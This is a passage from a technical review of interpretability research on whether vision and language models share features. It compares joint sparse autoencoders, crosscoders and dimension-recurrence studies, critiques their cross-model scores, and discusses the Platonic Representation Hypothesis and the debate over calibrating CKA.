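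The cross-reconstruction scores have a similar problem. With SPARC, a code from one model explained an average of 0.51 of the variance in another, compared with 0.29 for the universal SAE. But SPARC selects the features in DINOv2's code partly by using CLIP's scores. Choosing 64 features out of 8,192 can convey more than 500 bits about an image, and some of that information comes from CLIP, the model that the code is supposed to predict.

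The universal SAE also seems to have trained badly in this comparison. It explained only 0.11 of DINOv2's variance from DINOv2's own code, while Thasarathan and colleagues reported 0.77 on patch tokens. In a version with ten encoders, the code from Swin, an image model, rebuilt the vectors of E5, a text model, almost as well as E5's own code did (0.790 versus 0.794). That result is hard to explain if the code depends on the particular image and caption. The gap between 0.80 and 0.22 therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods.

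Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested whether the name of an object could be used to locate it in DINOv2's patches, although DINOv2 was not trained on text. They multiplied the code for the name by the code for the image and traced which patches increased the result. The overlap between the highlighted area and the object's true outline averaged 0.143 with joint selection and 0.129 with separate selection. CLIP, which was trained to connect images and text, scored 0.157 without an SAE. SPARC's shared features are thus useful across models, but joint selection improved them much less here than on the Jaccard measure.

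### Selecting features from one model alone

A stricter test trains the dictionary jointly and then computes each code from one model's scores alone. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this with four language models of between one and two billion parameters. For each feature, they took the 50 text tokens with the highest coefficients in each model and counted how many coincided across models. These are the medians:

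| Method | Joint selection | Selection from one model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 34 | 0 |
| Universal SAE | – | 28 |
| SharedSAE | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 13.5 |

SPARC's median agreement between models falls to zero when each model selects its own features. However, the medians for joint and separate selection cover different sets of features. About 7,000 features were active often enough to count under joint selection, compared with about 29,000 under separate selection. Ognev and colleagues therefore attribute the zero to the use of many more features rather than to disagreement about the ones that joint selection favours. Even so, most features that the models activate under separate selection do not coincide.

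The universal SAE does much better on this test, probably because its training always computes the code from a single model. Ognev and colleagues' proposed method, SharedSAE, combines the two approaches by adding scores across models in half of the training steps and using one randomly chosen model's scores in the other half. It also rescales the scores before adding them. Without rescaling, one of the four language models, Gemma 3, had about 93% of the influence on the selection.

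SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. The cross-reconstruction loss was essential for a common code. In a shorter experiment, removing this loss barely changed each model's reconstruction from its own code, but the variance explained in other models fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Features were still selected jointly across the models, but their coefficients did not have a common meaning.

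These results come from text, so SPARC might hold up better on CLIP and DINOv2, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did not report the corresponding test for vision models. They also used only one random seed, so it is unknown how many of SPARC's features would recur in a run with a different seed.

### Differences between pairs of vision models

Joint selection may raise all of SPARC's cross-reconstruction scores, but comparing pairs of models within one dictionary can still be informative. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on five image encoders. These are the R² values for four of them:

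| Model that produces the code | CLIP's vectors | SigLIP 2's vectors | DINOv2's vectors | ViT's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| ViT | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

CLIP and SigLIP 2 predict each other best, averaging 0.60 over the two directions, while the other pairs average between 0.50 and 0.54. This is as expected if training on captions produces additional shared features. However, the advantage is modest, and DINOv2's code explains more than half of CLIP's variance even though DINOv2 was trained without captions.

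The values are much higher than the average of 0.33 between models for the universal SAE in Thasarathan and colleagues' experiment. Besides the joint selection, a likely reason is that SPARC's vectors describe whole images. Two models may both encode that a picture contains a dog but encode individual patches quite differently.

Adding models can also make reconstruction worse. DINOv2's score for reconstruction from its own code fell from 0.68 with five image encoders to 0.38 with ten image and text encoders. Swin scored 0.58 with five encoders but −1.57 in a dictionary shared by only DINOv2, Swin and a ViT, which is far worse than predicting the average vector. A low score in a joint dictionary can therefore result from failed training rather than from unusual features in the model.

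### A shared dictionary and several private ones

SPARC and the universal SAE share only the numbering of features between models, whereas Zhu and Luo's gated bottleneck sparse autoencoder (GB-SAE) also shares the feature directions. The GB-SAE has one dictionary shared by all models and a private dictionary for each model's remaining content.

Tokens from different models must have the same width before they can share directions. GB-SAE multiplies each model's tokens by a fixed random matrix to make them 768 wide. This roughly preserves the distances between tokens of the same model, but it does not align different models. If the directions for fur in DINOv2 and SigLIP are unrelated, they stay unrelated after the multiplication.

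A single SAE encoder then computes a code z for every model, with 6,144 features and K = 32. Each feature j has a learned gate gⱼ between 0 and 1, which splits its coefficient into a shared part gⱼzⱼ and a private part (1 − gⱼ)zⱼ. The reconstruction for model i is

âᵢ = (g ⊙ zᵢ)Dˢʰ + ((1 − g) ⊙ zᵢ)Dᵢᵖʳ,

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature, Dˢʰ is the shared dictionary and Dᵢᵖʳ is the model's private one. If a feature has a coefficient of 5 and a gate of 0.9, it adds 4.5 times its shared direction and 0.5 times its private direction.

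The loss has four parts. The first measures the error of the full reconstruction. The second measures the error when only the shared dictionary contributes, which stops the private dictionaries from dominating the reconstruction. The third rewards similar shared codes for the same patch in different models. The last is the average of gⱼ(1 − gⱼ), which pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. This penalty falls from 0.25 at a gate of 0.5 to 0.09 at a gate of 0.9.

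Zhu and Luo trained GB-SAE on a supervised ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, and compared it with their own runs of the earlier methods:

| Method | R² of the full reconstruction from a model's own code | R² offered as the cross-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.71 | – |
| Universal SAE | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| GB-SAE | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The last column reports two different measures. For the universal SAE and SPARC, it shows how well a code from one model reconstructs another model's tokens. For GB-SAE, it shows how well the shared dictionary reconstructs a model's tokens from that model's own code. Zhu and Luo call these the closest corresponding measures, but GB-SAE's task is considerably easier.

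A shared dictionary can score well without any shared features. Suppose a third of its directions describe the ViT, a third describe SigLIP and a third describe DINOv2, and each model uses only its own third. The dictionary could reconstruct the activations of all three models, but no feature would ever be active in more than one of them. The third part of the loss discourages this arrangement but does not rule it out.

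GB-SAE's shared R² of 0.54 implies that the three models' shared codes differ substantially. If the codes were identical, the shared dictionary would produce the same vector for all three models. For example, if a patch's tokens after the random projections are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the best single reconstruction is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which leaves a squared error of ⅔ for each token. More generally, if the three models' projected tokens are uncorrelated with each other, identical codes can give an average R² of at most ⅓, well below the reported 0.54.

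Zhu and Luo's retrieval test supports the same conclusion. They took the shared reconstruction of an image from one model and looked for the most similar reconstruction from another. In a version with four models and 5,000 images, the nearest reconstruction came from the same image 3% of the time. That is about 150 times the chance rate, so the shared codes contain common information, but if they were identical, the match would have been correct every time. Searching with the projected tokens did no better than chance, which supports the assumption that these tokens are unrelated.

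Changing the loss weights showed the same trade-off. More weight on the shared reconstruction worsened retrieval, and more weight on agreement between codes worsened reconstruction. Some of this trade-off comes from using one set of directions for models that have not been aligned.

Shared features include clouds, children and textures. DINOv2's private features mainly concern geometry and spatial patterns, as do the features that the universal SAE assigned to DINOv2 alone. SigLIP's private features represent objects in a way that Zhu and Luo connect to its training with language.

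Zhu and Luo also tested the dictionary on CLIP, which had not been used to train it. They kept the SAE encoder, gates and shared dictionary fixed, replaced the random projection with a learned linear map, and trained a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared dictionary explained about half of the variance (0.48 to 0.50, depending on the loss), and the full reconstruction explained 0.83 of it.

The second figure is surprisingly high, since separate SAEs explained only 0.71 for the original three models. The learned map may explain this. If the score measures how well GB-SAE rebuilds the map's output, the map can raise the score by discarding parts of CLIP's tokens that the dictionaries cannot represent. A useful control would repeat the procedure with a random shared dictionary. If CLIP scored nearly as well, the result would come from the map's flexibility rather than from features common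 to CLIP and the other models.

### Crosscoders and their bias

The idea of separate shared and private features also has a history in language models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders to follow features through the layers of a language model and to compare different models. A crosscoder adds up the scores from all models and produces one code for them together:

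z = ReLU(Σₛ Wˢaˢ + b).

Each model has its own decoder directions, as in SPARC, but not its own coefficients. Co-firing therefore has no meaning in a crosscoder. Researchers instead compare the lengths of a feature's directions in models A and B:

‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖).

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a value near 0 or 1 indicates a feature that belongs to one model. Directions of length 3 and 1 give 0.75.

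The original crosscoder's loss includes an L1 penalty that multiplies each coefficient by the summed lengths of the feature's directions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* why this loss favours shared features when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature in the models. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty for each model where it occurs. A feature found in one model then lowers the loss by 3, and a feature shared by two models lowers it by 6. If there is room for only one more feature, training will tend to learn the shared one.

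A feature specific to one model has to explain more than a shared one to be included in a joint dictionary, so training often merges several unrelated things into it. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two versions of a language model, the features specific to one version were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. The same difference appeared in an artificial dataset with known features when the dictionary was small, but not when it had ample room.

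As a remedy, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual value. These features could represent much of the common content at a low penalty, so the others could represent more of the differences. The remaining model-specific features became less frequent and easier to interpret. Each designated feature had the same direction in both models. Requiring this would make little sense for CLIP and DINOv2, whose axes are unrelated, but one could instead require each shared feature's two directions to have the same length.

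*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) removes the competition more directly by reserving features for each model. The dictionary has one part for model A, one for model B and one for both. Features in A's part cannot contribute to the reconstruction of B, so training does not push them to become shared. On artificial data, this version found more of the features that belonged to only one model than either the standard crosscoder or the one with designated shared features. It also mislabelled more shared features as specific to one model.

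On the artificial data, all three kinds of crosscoder learned shared features earlier than model-specific ones, which is another sign of the bias. Stopping training early may therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

The L1 penalty can also cause the opposite error and make a shared feature look specific, as it did in Minder and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Gemma 2. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, deals with such errors by training a second "null" crosscoder as a control. It accepts the division into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

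Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether features were specific to one model without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one language model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each feature. They then added the feature to both models' activations and used a third language model to judge whether the two outputs had changed in the same way. If a feature's effect did not transfer, that was evidence that the feature was specific to one model. An equivalent test for vision encoders could use a linear map to transfer DINOv2's vanishing-point features into SigLIP.

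Training also pushes the universal SAE and SPARC towards shared features, even without an L1 penalty, because a feature that helps reconstruct the activations of three models uses only one of the K active entries in the code.

### Fitting new models to an existing dictionary

Some methods keep a trained dictionary fixed and train a connection from a new model to it. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, connected CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA to SAEs trained on a language model's text activations. I-JEPA is a vision encoder that learns by predicting the representations of hidden image regions. The SAE features already have written descriptions, so an image patch of a dog could activate a feature labeled "dog".

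Kravets and colleagues trained a linear map from image patches to the language model, using one loss to produce the right text and another to make the mapped patches easy to rebuild with the SAEs. For DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, adding the second loss roughly tripled how often the strongest features described something in the image. Without it, image tokens in Gemma came to resemble text tokens only in the late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B they never did. Much of the match therefore comes from the added loss.

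The differences between encoders are more informative because all three had the same training procedure. When a feature corresponded to an object in the picture, its most activating patch was inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. CLIP's tokens often contain information about objects elsewhere in the image, so comparing features patch by patch may underestimate what CLIP and DINOv2 have in common, because both could represent the same cat in different patches.

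Ognev and colleagues also added new language models to a finished SharedSAE. They left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three and then trained only an SAE encoder and decoder for the missing model. With features selected from its own activations alone, the new model's reconstruction explained about 98% as much variance as a separate SAE. This is stronger evidence of a common code than joint training provides, because the new model could not influence which features the dictionary contained, although its decoder directions could still adapt. When Ognev and colleagues instead used a linear map to one of the original models, the figure for Gemma 3 fell from 98% to 69%.

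### What a joint dictionary can prove

A joint dictionary that accurately reconstructs several models' activations shows that a common code is sufficient to describe them. By itself, this is a weak result, because a joint dictionary can do this without containing any shared features. For example, concatenating a DINOv2 dictionary and a CLIP dictionary of 6,144 features each would produce a joint dictionary of 12,288 features, none of them shared. It would describe both models as well as the original dictionaries did, provided that it could use as many active features as the two combined.

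The result is stronger if the joint dictionary is no larger than a separate one and if a code computed from one model alone can reconstruct another model's activations. The universal SAE partly meets both conditions.

However, one model's code could rebuild part of another model's tokens even if the two had learned nothing similar, because both receive the same image. Even a network with random weights preserves information about colours and edges. Training a joint dictionary on DINOv2 and an untrained ViT would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared input. If the untrained network scored nearly as well as SigLIP, the common code would be weak evidence that training had produced similar features.

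A joint dictionary cannot show that the models would arrive at the same features separately, because the errors of all the models influence which features it learns. Training favours sharing, so a feature that stays specific to DINOv2 is better evidence of a real difference than a shared feature is of a real similarity. This holds only if direct attempts to predict that feature from the other model's tokens also fail.

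## Which features recur across many vision models

Training one dictionary jointly on several models can make features look more widely shared than they are, and the joint dictionaries tested on vision models cover at most ten encoders. Mahner and colleagues avoid both problems by describing each of 162 vision models separately with 50 dimensions, then checking how often each dimension recurs in the other models. These dimensions are coarse, so they capture less detail than thousands of sparse features would. The 162 models include CLIP and the original DINO but not SigLIP or DINOv2.

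### From similarities to dimensions

The photographs come from THINGS, a database of everyday objects, with 12 pictures for each of 1,854 categories. For each photograph, Mahner and colleagues take one vector from the model's penultimate layer. They then calculate the similarity of every two photographs i and j:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where zᵢ is the vector for photograph i and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The result is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones.

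The next step looks for a table W of nonnegative numbers, with one row per photograph and 50 columns, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ.

Each column of the table is a dimension, and its entries are the photographs' loadings. The similarity of two photographs is roughly the sum of the products of their loadings on each dimension. Suppose a terrier has loadings of (0.9, 0.1) on two dimensions, a poodle (0.8, 0.2) and a fire engine (0.1, 0.9). The table gives a similarity of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 for the two dogs, but only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 for the terrier and the fire engine.

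This method is a form of NMF, not an SAE. An SAE feature has a direction in the encoder's own space, so researchers can find it in new images or subtract it from a token. A dimension here is only a list of 22,248 loadings, which doesn't show where in a photograph a property appears. Properties that vary little across the photographs barely affect the distances and are unlikely to get a dimension.

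### How much the models share

A dimension's universality is its average match with the other 161 models, calculated using the squared cosines, Hungarian matching and chance correction described earlier. Scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the median ceiling of 0.84. This ceiling holds the network fixed, and retraining each network with a new seed would probably lower it.

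A score of 0.54 could mean that every model matches the dimension moderately well, or that about two thirds match it at the ceiling and the rest don't match it at all, so the score doesn't show how many models contain the dimension.

Mahner and colleagues also scored descriptions that owe nothing to training:

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
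| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random numbers | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

Untrained networks of 79 different designs agreed with one another at least as well as trained models did. Feeding the same photographs through random filters is therefore enough to produce shared dimensions, so a high average score does not by itself show that models learned the same things. However, the dimensions shared by trained models are almost absent from the untrained networks and the pixels, which is evidence that the models learned them.

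### What the recurring dimensions represent

To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues grouped all 8,100 into 1,059 clusters and picked a representative from each. For each one, online participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings, at most one per object category, and judged whether they shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither.

Participants recognised nothing in common within 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They saw a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance, in 80% of the most universal group. A prepared-food dimension, which most participants labelled as conceptual, had a universality of 0.30. One for green plants, which they labelled as both conceptual and visual, scored 0.29, and one for round, dial-like objects scored 0.15. A dimension that mixed animals, tools, people and food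 scored 0.01.

These percentages are shares of the clusters, not of all 8,100 dimensions, because each cluster contributed one representative, whatever its size. The labels were only moderately reliable. Individual participants agreed with the majority about 65% of the time, and two halves of the participants chose the same majority label in 57% of splits.

Two analyses that don't depend on the participants support the result. The first measures how much of a dimension's variation follows object categories:

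η² = variation between categories / total variation.

η² is 1 if all 12 pictures of each object have the same loading, and about 0.08 if loadings are random. Across all dimensions, η² had a rank correlation of 0.63 with universality. About 78% of the variation was between categories in the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least universal tenth.

In the second analysis, Mahner and colleagues predicted the loadings from the names of the objects and, separately, from simple image statistics such as colour and contrast. Dimensions that the names predicted well tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.62 between predictability and universality. The correlation was zero when the predictions came from image statistics.

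The choice of layer matters because penultimate layers often separate object categories, particularly in networks trained to classify them. When the researchers repeated the analysis a tenth of the way through each network, participants labelled only 3% of dimensions as purely conceptual and 14% as both conceptual and visual. Average universality there was 0.377, about twice the figure for the penultimate layer. The models therefore seem to have more similar representations of early visual properties than of objects, as Vielhaben and colleagues also found. At every depth, though, the more universal dimensions were easier to interpret and more conceptual than the rest.

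### Architecture, data and training task

A model's average universality had almost no relation to its size (a correlation of 0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Mahner and colleagues also compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect:

| What differed | Models | Size of the effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, all trained to classify ImageNet | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | No |
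| ImageNet with 1,000 classes or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 | g = −0.18 | No |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised training | 10 | g = 1.76 | No (p = 0.065) |
| Training with images alone, with captions or with both | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | No (p = 0.43) |
| Visual task, same ResNet-50 design and images | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | Yes |

ω² estimates what share of the variation between models the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Contrastive training, the method used to train CLIP, teaches a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

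The 23 ResNets come from Taskonomy, a benchmark that trains the same network architecture on many visual tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional image properties had the least universal ones, with image denoising last. Average universality scores were low for every task group, between 0.05 and 0.12.

The paper's conclusion that no single design choice accounts for universality is well supported for size and accuracy, but less so for the training objective. The estimated effects of self-supervised method and captions were large, but with only nine or ten models, even a large effect can easily miss statistical significance. The Taskonomy result shows directly that the objective can matter.

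Training data can also affect the scores. Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores, but those collections all cover a broad range of subjects. Among four other networks, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, one trained on places scored 0.086, and two trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. The datasets also differed in size, so variety may not be the only cause of these differences.

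### Shared components in other networks

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, studied the same question with principal components, which are perpendicular directions in a layer's activity, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. They calculated the components for layers throughout each network, using only each unit's maximum activity over each of 72,128 COCO photographs.

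They then used linear regression on 872 other photographs to predict each component from all the sampled layers of another network. A component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values across all the other networks. To measure similarity to the brain, they predicted the same component from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the 872 photographs.

| Set of networks | Networks | Components | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | After controlling for component rank |
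|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different seeds | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different architectures | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different training tasks | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained, different seeds | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In all three trained sets, most components had a universality near 0 and a small group scored close to 1. The first row compares networks that differed only in their seed, a comparison that many studies of different encoders lack. Most components in these networks were also unshared, so a component that appears in only one network needn't reflect its architecture or task. The comparison with the other sets is inexact because the networks in the first row were smaller and learned from a smaller dataset, Tiny ImageNet.

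The regression can combine many units from the other network, which helps explain why some scores approach 1 while Mahner and colleagues' highest score was 0.54. However, Chen and Bonner found a similar pattern when they predicted each component from a single unit.

The most universal components near the output again represented meaning. In the penultimate layers of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food. Similarities between photographs based on these components correlated at 0.37 with similarities based on their captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal components and 0.05 for the most universal components in untrained networks. The components from untrained networks mainly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness.

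The networks in the architecture and task sets were all trained on ImageNet, so this experiment gives little evidence about the effect of different training data. In a preliminary test on four networks from the family that includes the face-trained one, Chen and Bonner still found a group of strongly shared components.

### Links with brains and human judgments

Mahner and colleagues compared their dimensions with recordings from two macaques that had seen the same 22,248 photographs. The 298 recording sites were in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Models with higher average universality predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74. Within each model, the 25 most universal dimensions also predicted the recordings better than the other 25.

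The human data are about 4.6 million judgments in which a person saw three objects and chose the odd one out. A model's prediction is the object left after pairing the two with the most similar loadings. Average universality correlated with accuracy on this task (0.76). The more universal half of the dimensions predicted the human choice correctly 42% of the time and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

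Object categories alone don't explain these links. After the researchers adjusted for how closely each model's dimensions follow categories, the correlation was still 0.76 for the macaques and fell to 0.58 for the human judgments.

The macaque result is better evidence than the human judgments that learning matters. Among untrained networks, universality was almost unrelated to how well a network predicted the macaque recordings (0.06), but it predicted accuracy on the human judgments (0.67). The photographs and the network designs can therefore produce part of the link with human judgments without training.

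In Chen and Bonner's experiment, untrained networks had the highest correlation between universality and brain similarity, but their shared components resembled brain activity much less than those of trained networks did. The correlation measures only whether the more universal components in a set tend to be the more brain-like ones, so it can be high even when their resemblance to brain activity is weak.

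Correlations across 162 models could also reflect differences between model families. For example, the Taskonomy networks all have low universality. If they also predict the brain data poorly, they would account for part of the correlation, even if universality were unrelated to brain prediction among CLIP models or ImageNet classifiers.

Changing models directly is more informative. Mahner and colleagues compared nine models before and after additional training to match human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average increased from 0.203 to 0.258. Accuracy on the odd-one-out task rose from 48% to 58%, and predictions of the macaque recordings also improved. Training a model to match human judgments can therefore make its dimensions more universal, which is further evidence that the training objective matters.

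### Are universal features the important ones?

Thasarathan and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.63 between how often a feature co-fires and its energy in the universal SAE. Mahner and colleagues found almost no link between universality and importance, with a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions and typically 0.08 within a model. They measured a dimension's importance by how much less of the similarity matrix the other dimensions explained when it was removed.

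The two importance measures are less different than they seem. If the decomposition has reached an optimum, the loss from removing a dimension with loadings w₁, w₂ and so on is proportional to

(Σ wᵢ²)².

Like energy, this quantity grows with how often and how strongly a dimension is active. For example, if a food dimension has a loading of 0.5 on each of 2,000 photographs and a clock dimension has the same loading on 200, their sums of squares are 500 and 50, so the food dimension is 100 times as important.

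The measures of universality differ more. In the universal SAE, features that are active more often have more co-fires, whereas Mahner and colleagues correct their score for how many photographs a dimension covers. Frequency could therefore produce a strong correlation in the universal SAE but not in Mahner and colleagues' study, even if the features behaved identically.

The range of features matters too. The universal SAE has 6,144 features, many of them probably rare and weak, whereas 50 dimensions can capture only a model's main patterns. Energy separated recurring features from the rest in Papadimitriou and colleagues' full dictionary, but it might not among their 512 strongest.

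Chen and Bonner's components fit this explanation. Universal components were mostly among those that explain the most variation, but scores varied widely even among the top ten.

The number of models and the training method could add to the difference. A feature shared by DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT counts as fully universal among the three but might be missing from most of the 162 models, which include networks trained to estimate depth or remove noise. Joint training also favours features useful to all three models, which may strengthen the link.

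### What coarse dimensions miss

Fifty dimensions are too few to have a separate one for each of 1,854 kinds of objects, or for narrower features such as bolts, dog faces or the edges of domes. Two models can therefore match broadly but differ in detail. For example, both may have a dimension for animals, while one distinguishes animals by species and the other by pose.

Coarse dimensions, like neurons that mix several features, can also hide agreement between models. If one model's dimension combines food and tools and another's combines food and plants, the two match poorly, even though a finer decomposition would reveal a food feature in both models. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover features in superposition. When they varied the number of dimensions from 10 to 200, the ranking of models stayed much the same up to 100, but the dimensions themselves may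 still have changed.

Research on the brain gives a reason to expect more shared detail among vision models. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) found that different people's visual cortices share information across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions. A description limited to the few dimensions with the most variation misses most of this shared information.

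This seems to conflict with another of Chen and Bonner's results. When they reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal components, its measured similarity to the visual cortex didn't fall and even rose slightly. But that measure compares the distances between photographs, which depend mostly on the components with the most variation, so it could miss many weaker dimensions that networks and brains also share.

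### How the photographs affect the result

THINGS favours dimensions that follow object categories, because its photographs are centred on single objects and grouped by category, with 12 in each. When Mahner and colleagues used only the 12 photographs from one category at a time, universality fell to chance level, which they attribute to having too few pictures. The study therefore does not show whether models use the same features to distinguish one dog from another.

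Mahner and colleagues repeated the main analysis with ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The ranking of models by average universality correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from THINGS. This suggests that the same models tend to be typical on both collections, but not that the same dimensions recur.

Agreement between models can change considerably depending on the images. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, textures and medical images. They measured how similarly each pair of models arranges the images in each dataset, then checked whether the pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on others.

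Whether the similarity between two models held across datasets depended mainly on the training objective, while architecture and size had little influence. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over to new datasets better than those among image classifiers or models trained with captions. Similarity varied most across datasets for pairs that were moderately similar, so a single dataset is a poor basis for judging how much such models share.

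The choice of images matters especially for the features that the universal SAE assigned to DINOv2, such as vanishing points and tilted scenes. Photographs centred on single objects probably vary little in these respects, so few of the 50 dimensions would represent these features even in a model that detects them well. Photographs of streets, corridors and rooms would better test whether other models share them.

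## What shared features show about convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and large models supposedly recover the reality behind them.

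Under the convergence hypothesis, models should become more alike as they become larger and more capable. Most dictionary studies compare a few encoders of similar size, so they can show that encoders are alike but not that the similarity increases with size and capability.

### Comparing neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare models by which pictures have similar vectors in each one, without looking for features. For every picture, they find its k nearest neighbours in each model, which are the pictures with the most similar vectors. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common.

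Here is an example with five pictures and k = 2:

| Picture | Nearest two in model A | Nearest two in model B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | Wolf, poodle | Poodle, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | Terrier, poodle | Poodle, terrier | 1 |
| Poodle | Terrier, sheep | Terrier, wolf | 0.5 |
| Sheep | Poodle, cloud | Wolf, poodle | 0.5 |
| Cloud | Sheep, poodle | Sheep, wolf | 0.5 |

The score is 0.7. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of pictures. That is 0.5 here, but about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures and k = 10.

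Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a separate benchmark each could solve, then measured how much the models within each group agreed. The models that solved the most tasks agreed most with one another.

This seems to conflict with the 162-model comparison by Mahner and colleagues, in which universality had almost no relation to ImageNet accuracy. Both results can hold, because a strong model may closely resemble other strong models and differ from weak ones, which would leave its average similarity to all models unchanged. The two studies also used different measures of similarity and ability.

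Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks rules out more representations. Second, larger models are more likely to contain the best representation and to find it. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which rules out still more representations.

They also prove convergence for an idealised kind of contrastive training, in which a model learns to tell which observations occur close together. Up to a constant, the best similarity between observations a and b is

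log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing both together. If cows and grass occur together four times as often as chance predicts, this is log 4, or about 1.39. The proof assumes that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, so both kinds of data have the same statistics. Real captions omit much of what a picture shows. This is a smaller problem for two image encoders, which receive the same picture, although CLIP's training still rewards only what helps to match captions.

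### Does overall similarity grow with scale?

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis, and most of the debate in 2026, is about comparisons between vision models and language models. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest neighbour score was only 0.16. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Other measures compare all the similarities at once. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) builds a table for each model of the similarity between every pair of pictures, centres both tables and takes the cosine between them. It is a global measure because it includes distant pairs as well as neighbours.

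*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such scores can rise with model size even when the models share nothing. Wider vectors raise the CKA expected by chance. Deeper models can also raise the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model give 384 scores, and the more scores there are, the higher the maximum tends to be by chance.

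To correct for this, they shuffle the pairing of images and captions, repeat the whole search over layers, and record the highest score each time. They then apply the same formula as Mahner and colleagues' chance correction, using the 95th percentile of these highest scores as the threshold a.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global arrangement.

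Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself can remove a global trend. The average CKA after shuffling n pictures is

√(p_A p_B) / (n − 1),

where p_A and p_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. With 1,024 pictures and 100 effective dimensions in each layer, this is about 0.10; with 200, it is about 0.20. The layer with the highest chance level largely determines the threshold a, even if the best real match is in another layer.

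Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has a best score of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.22. Calibration gives 0.22 for the small model and 0.18 for the large one, so the small model now scores higher. If the large model's best layer had a chance level of only 0.12, calibrating that layer alone would give 0.27, and the large model would still score higher.

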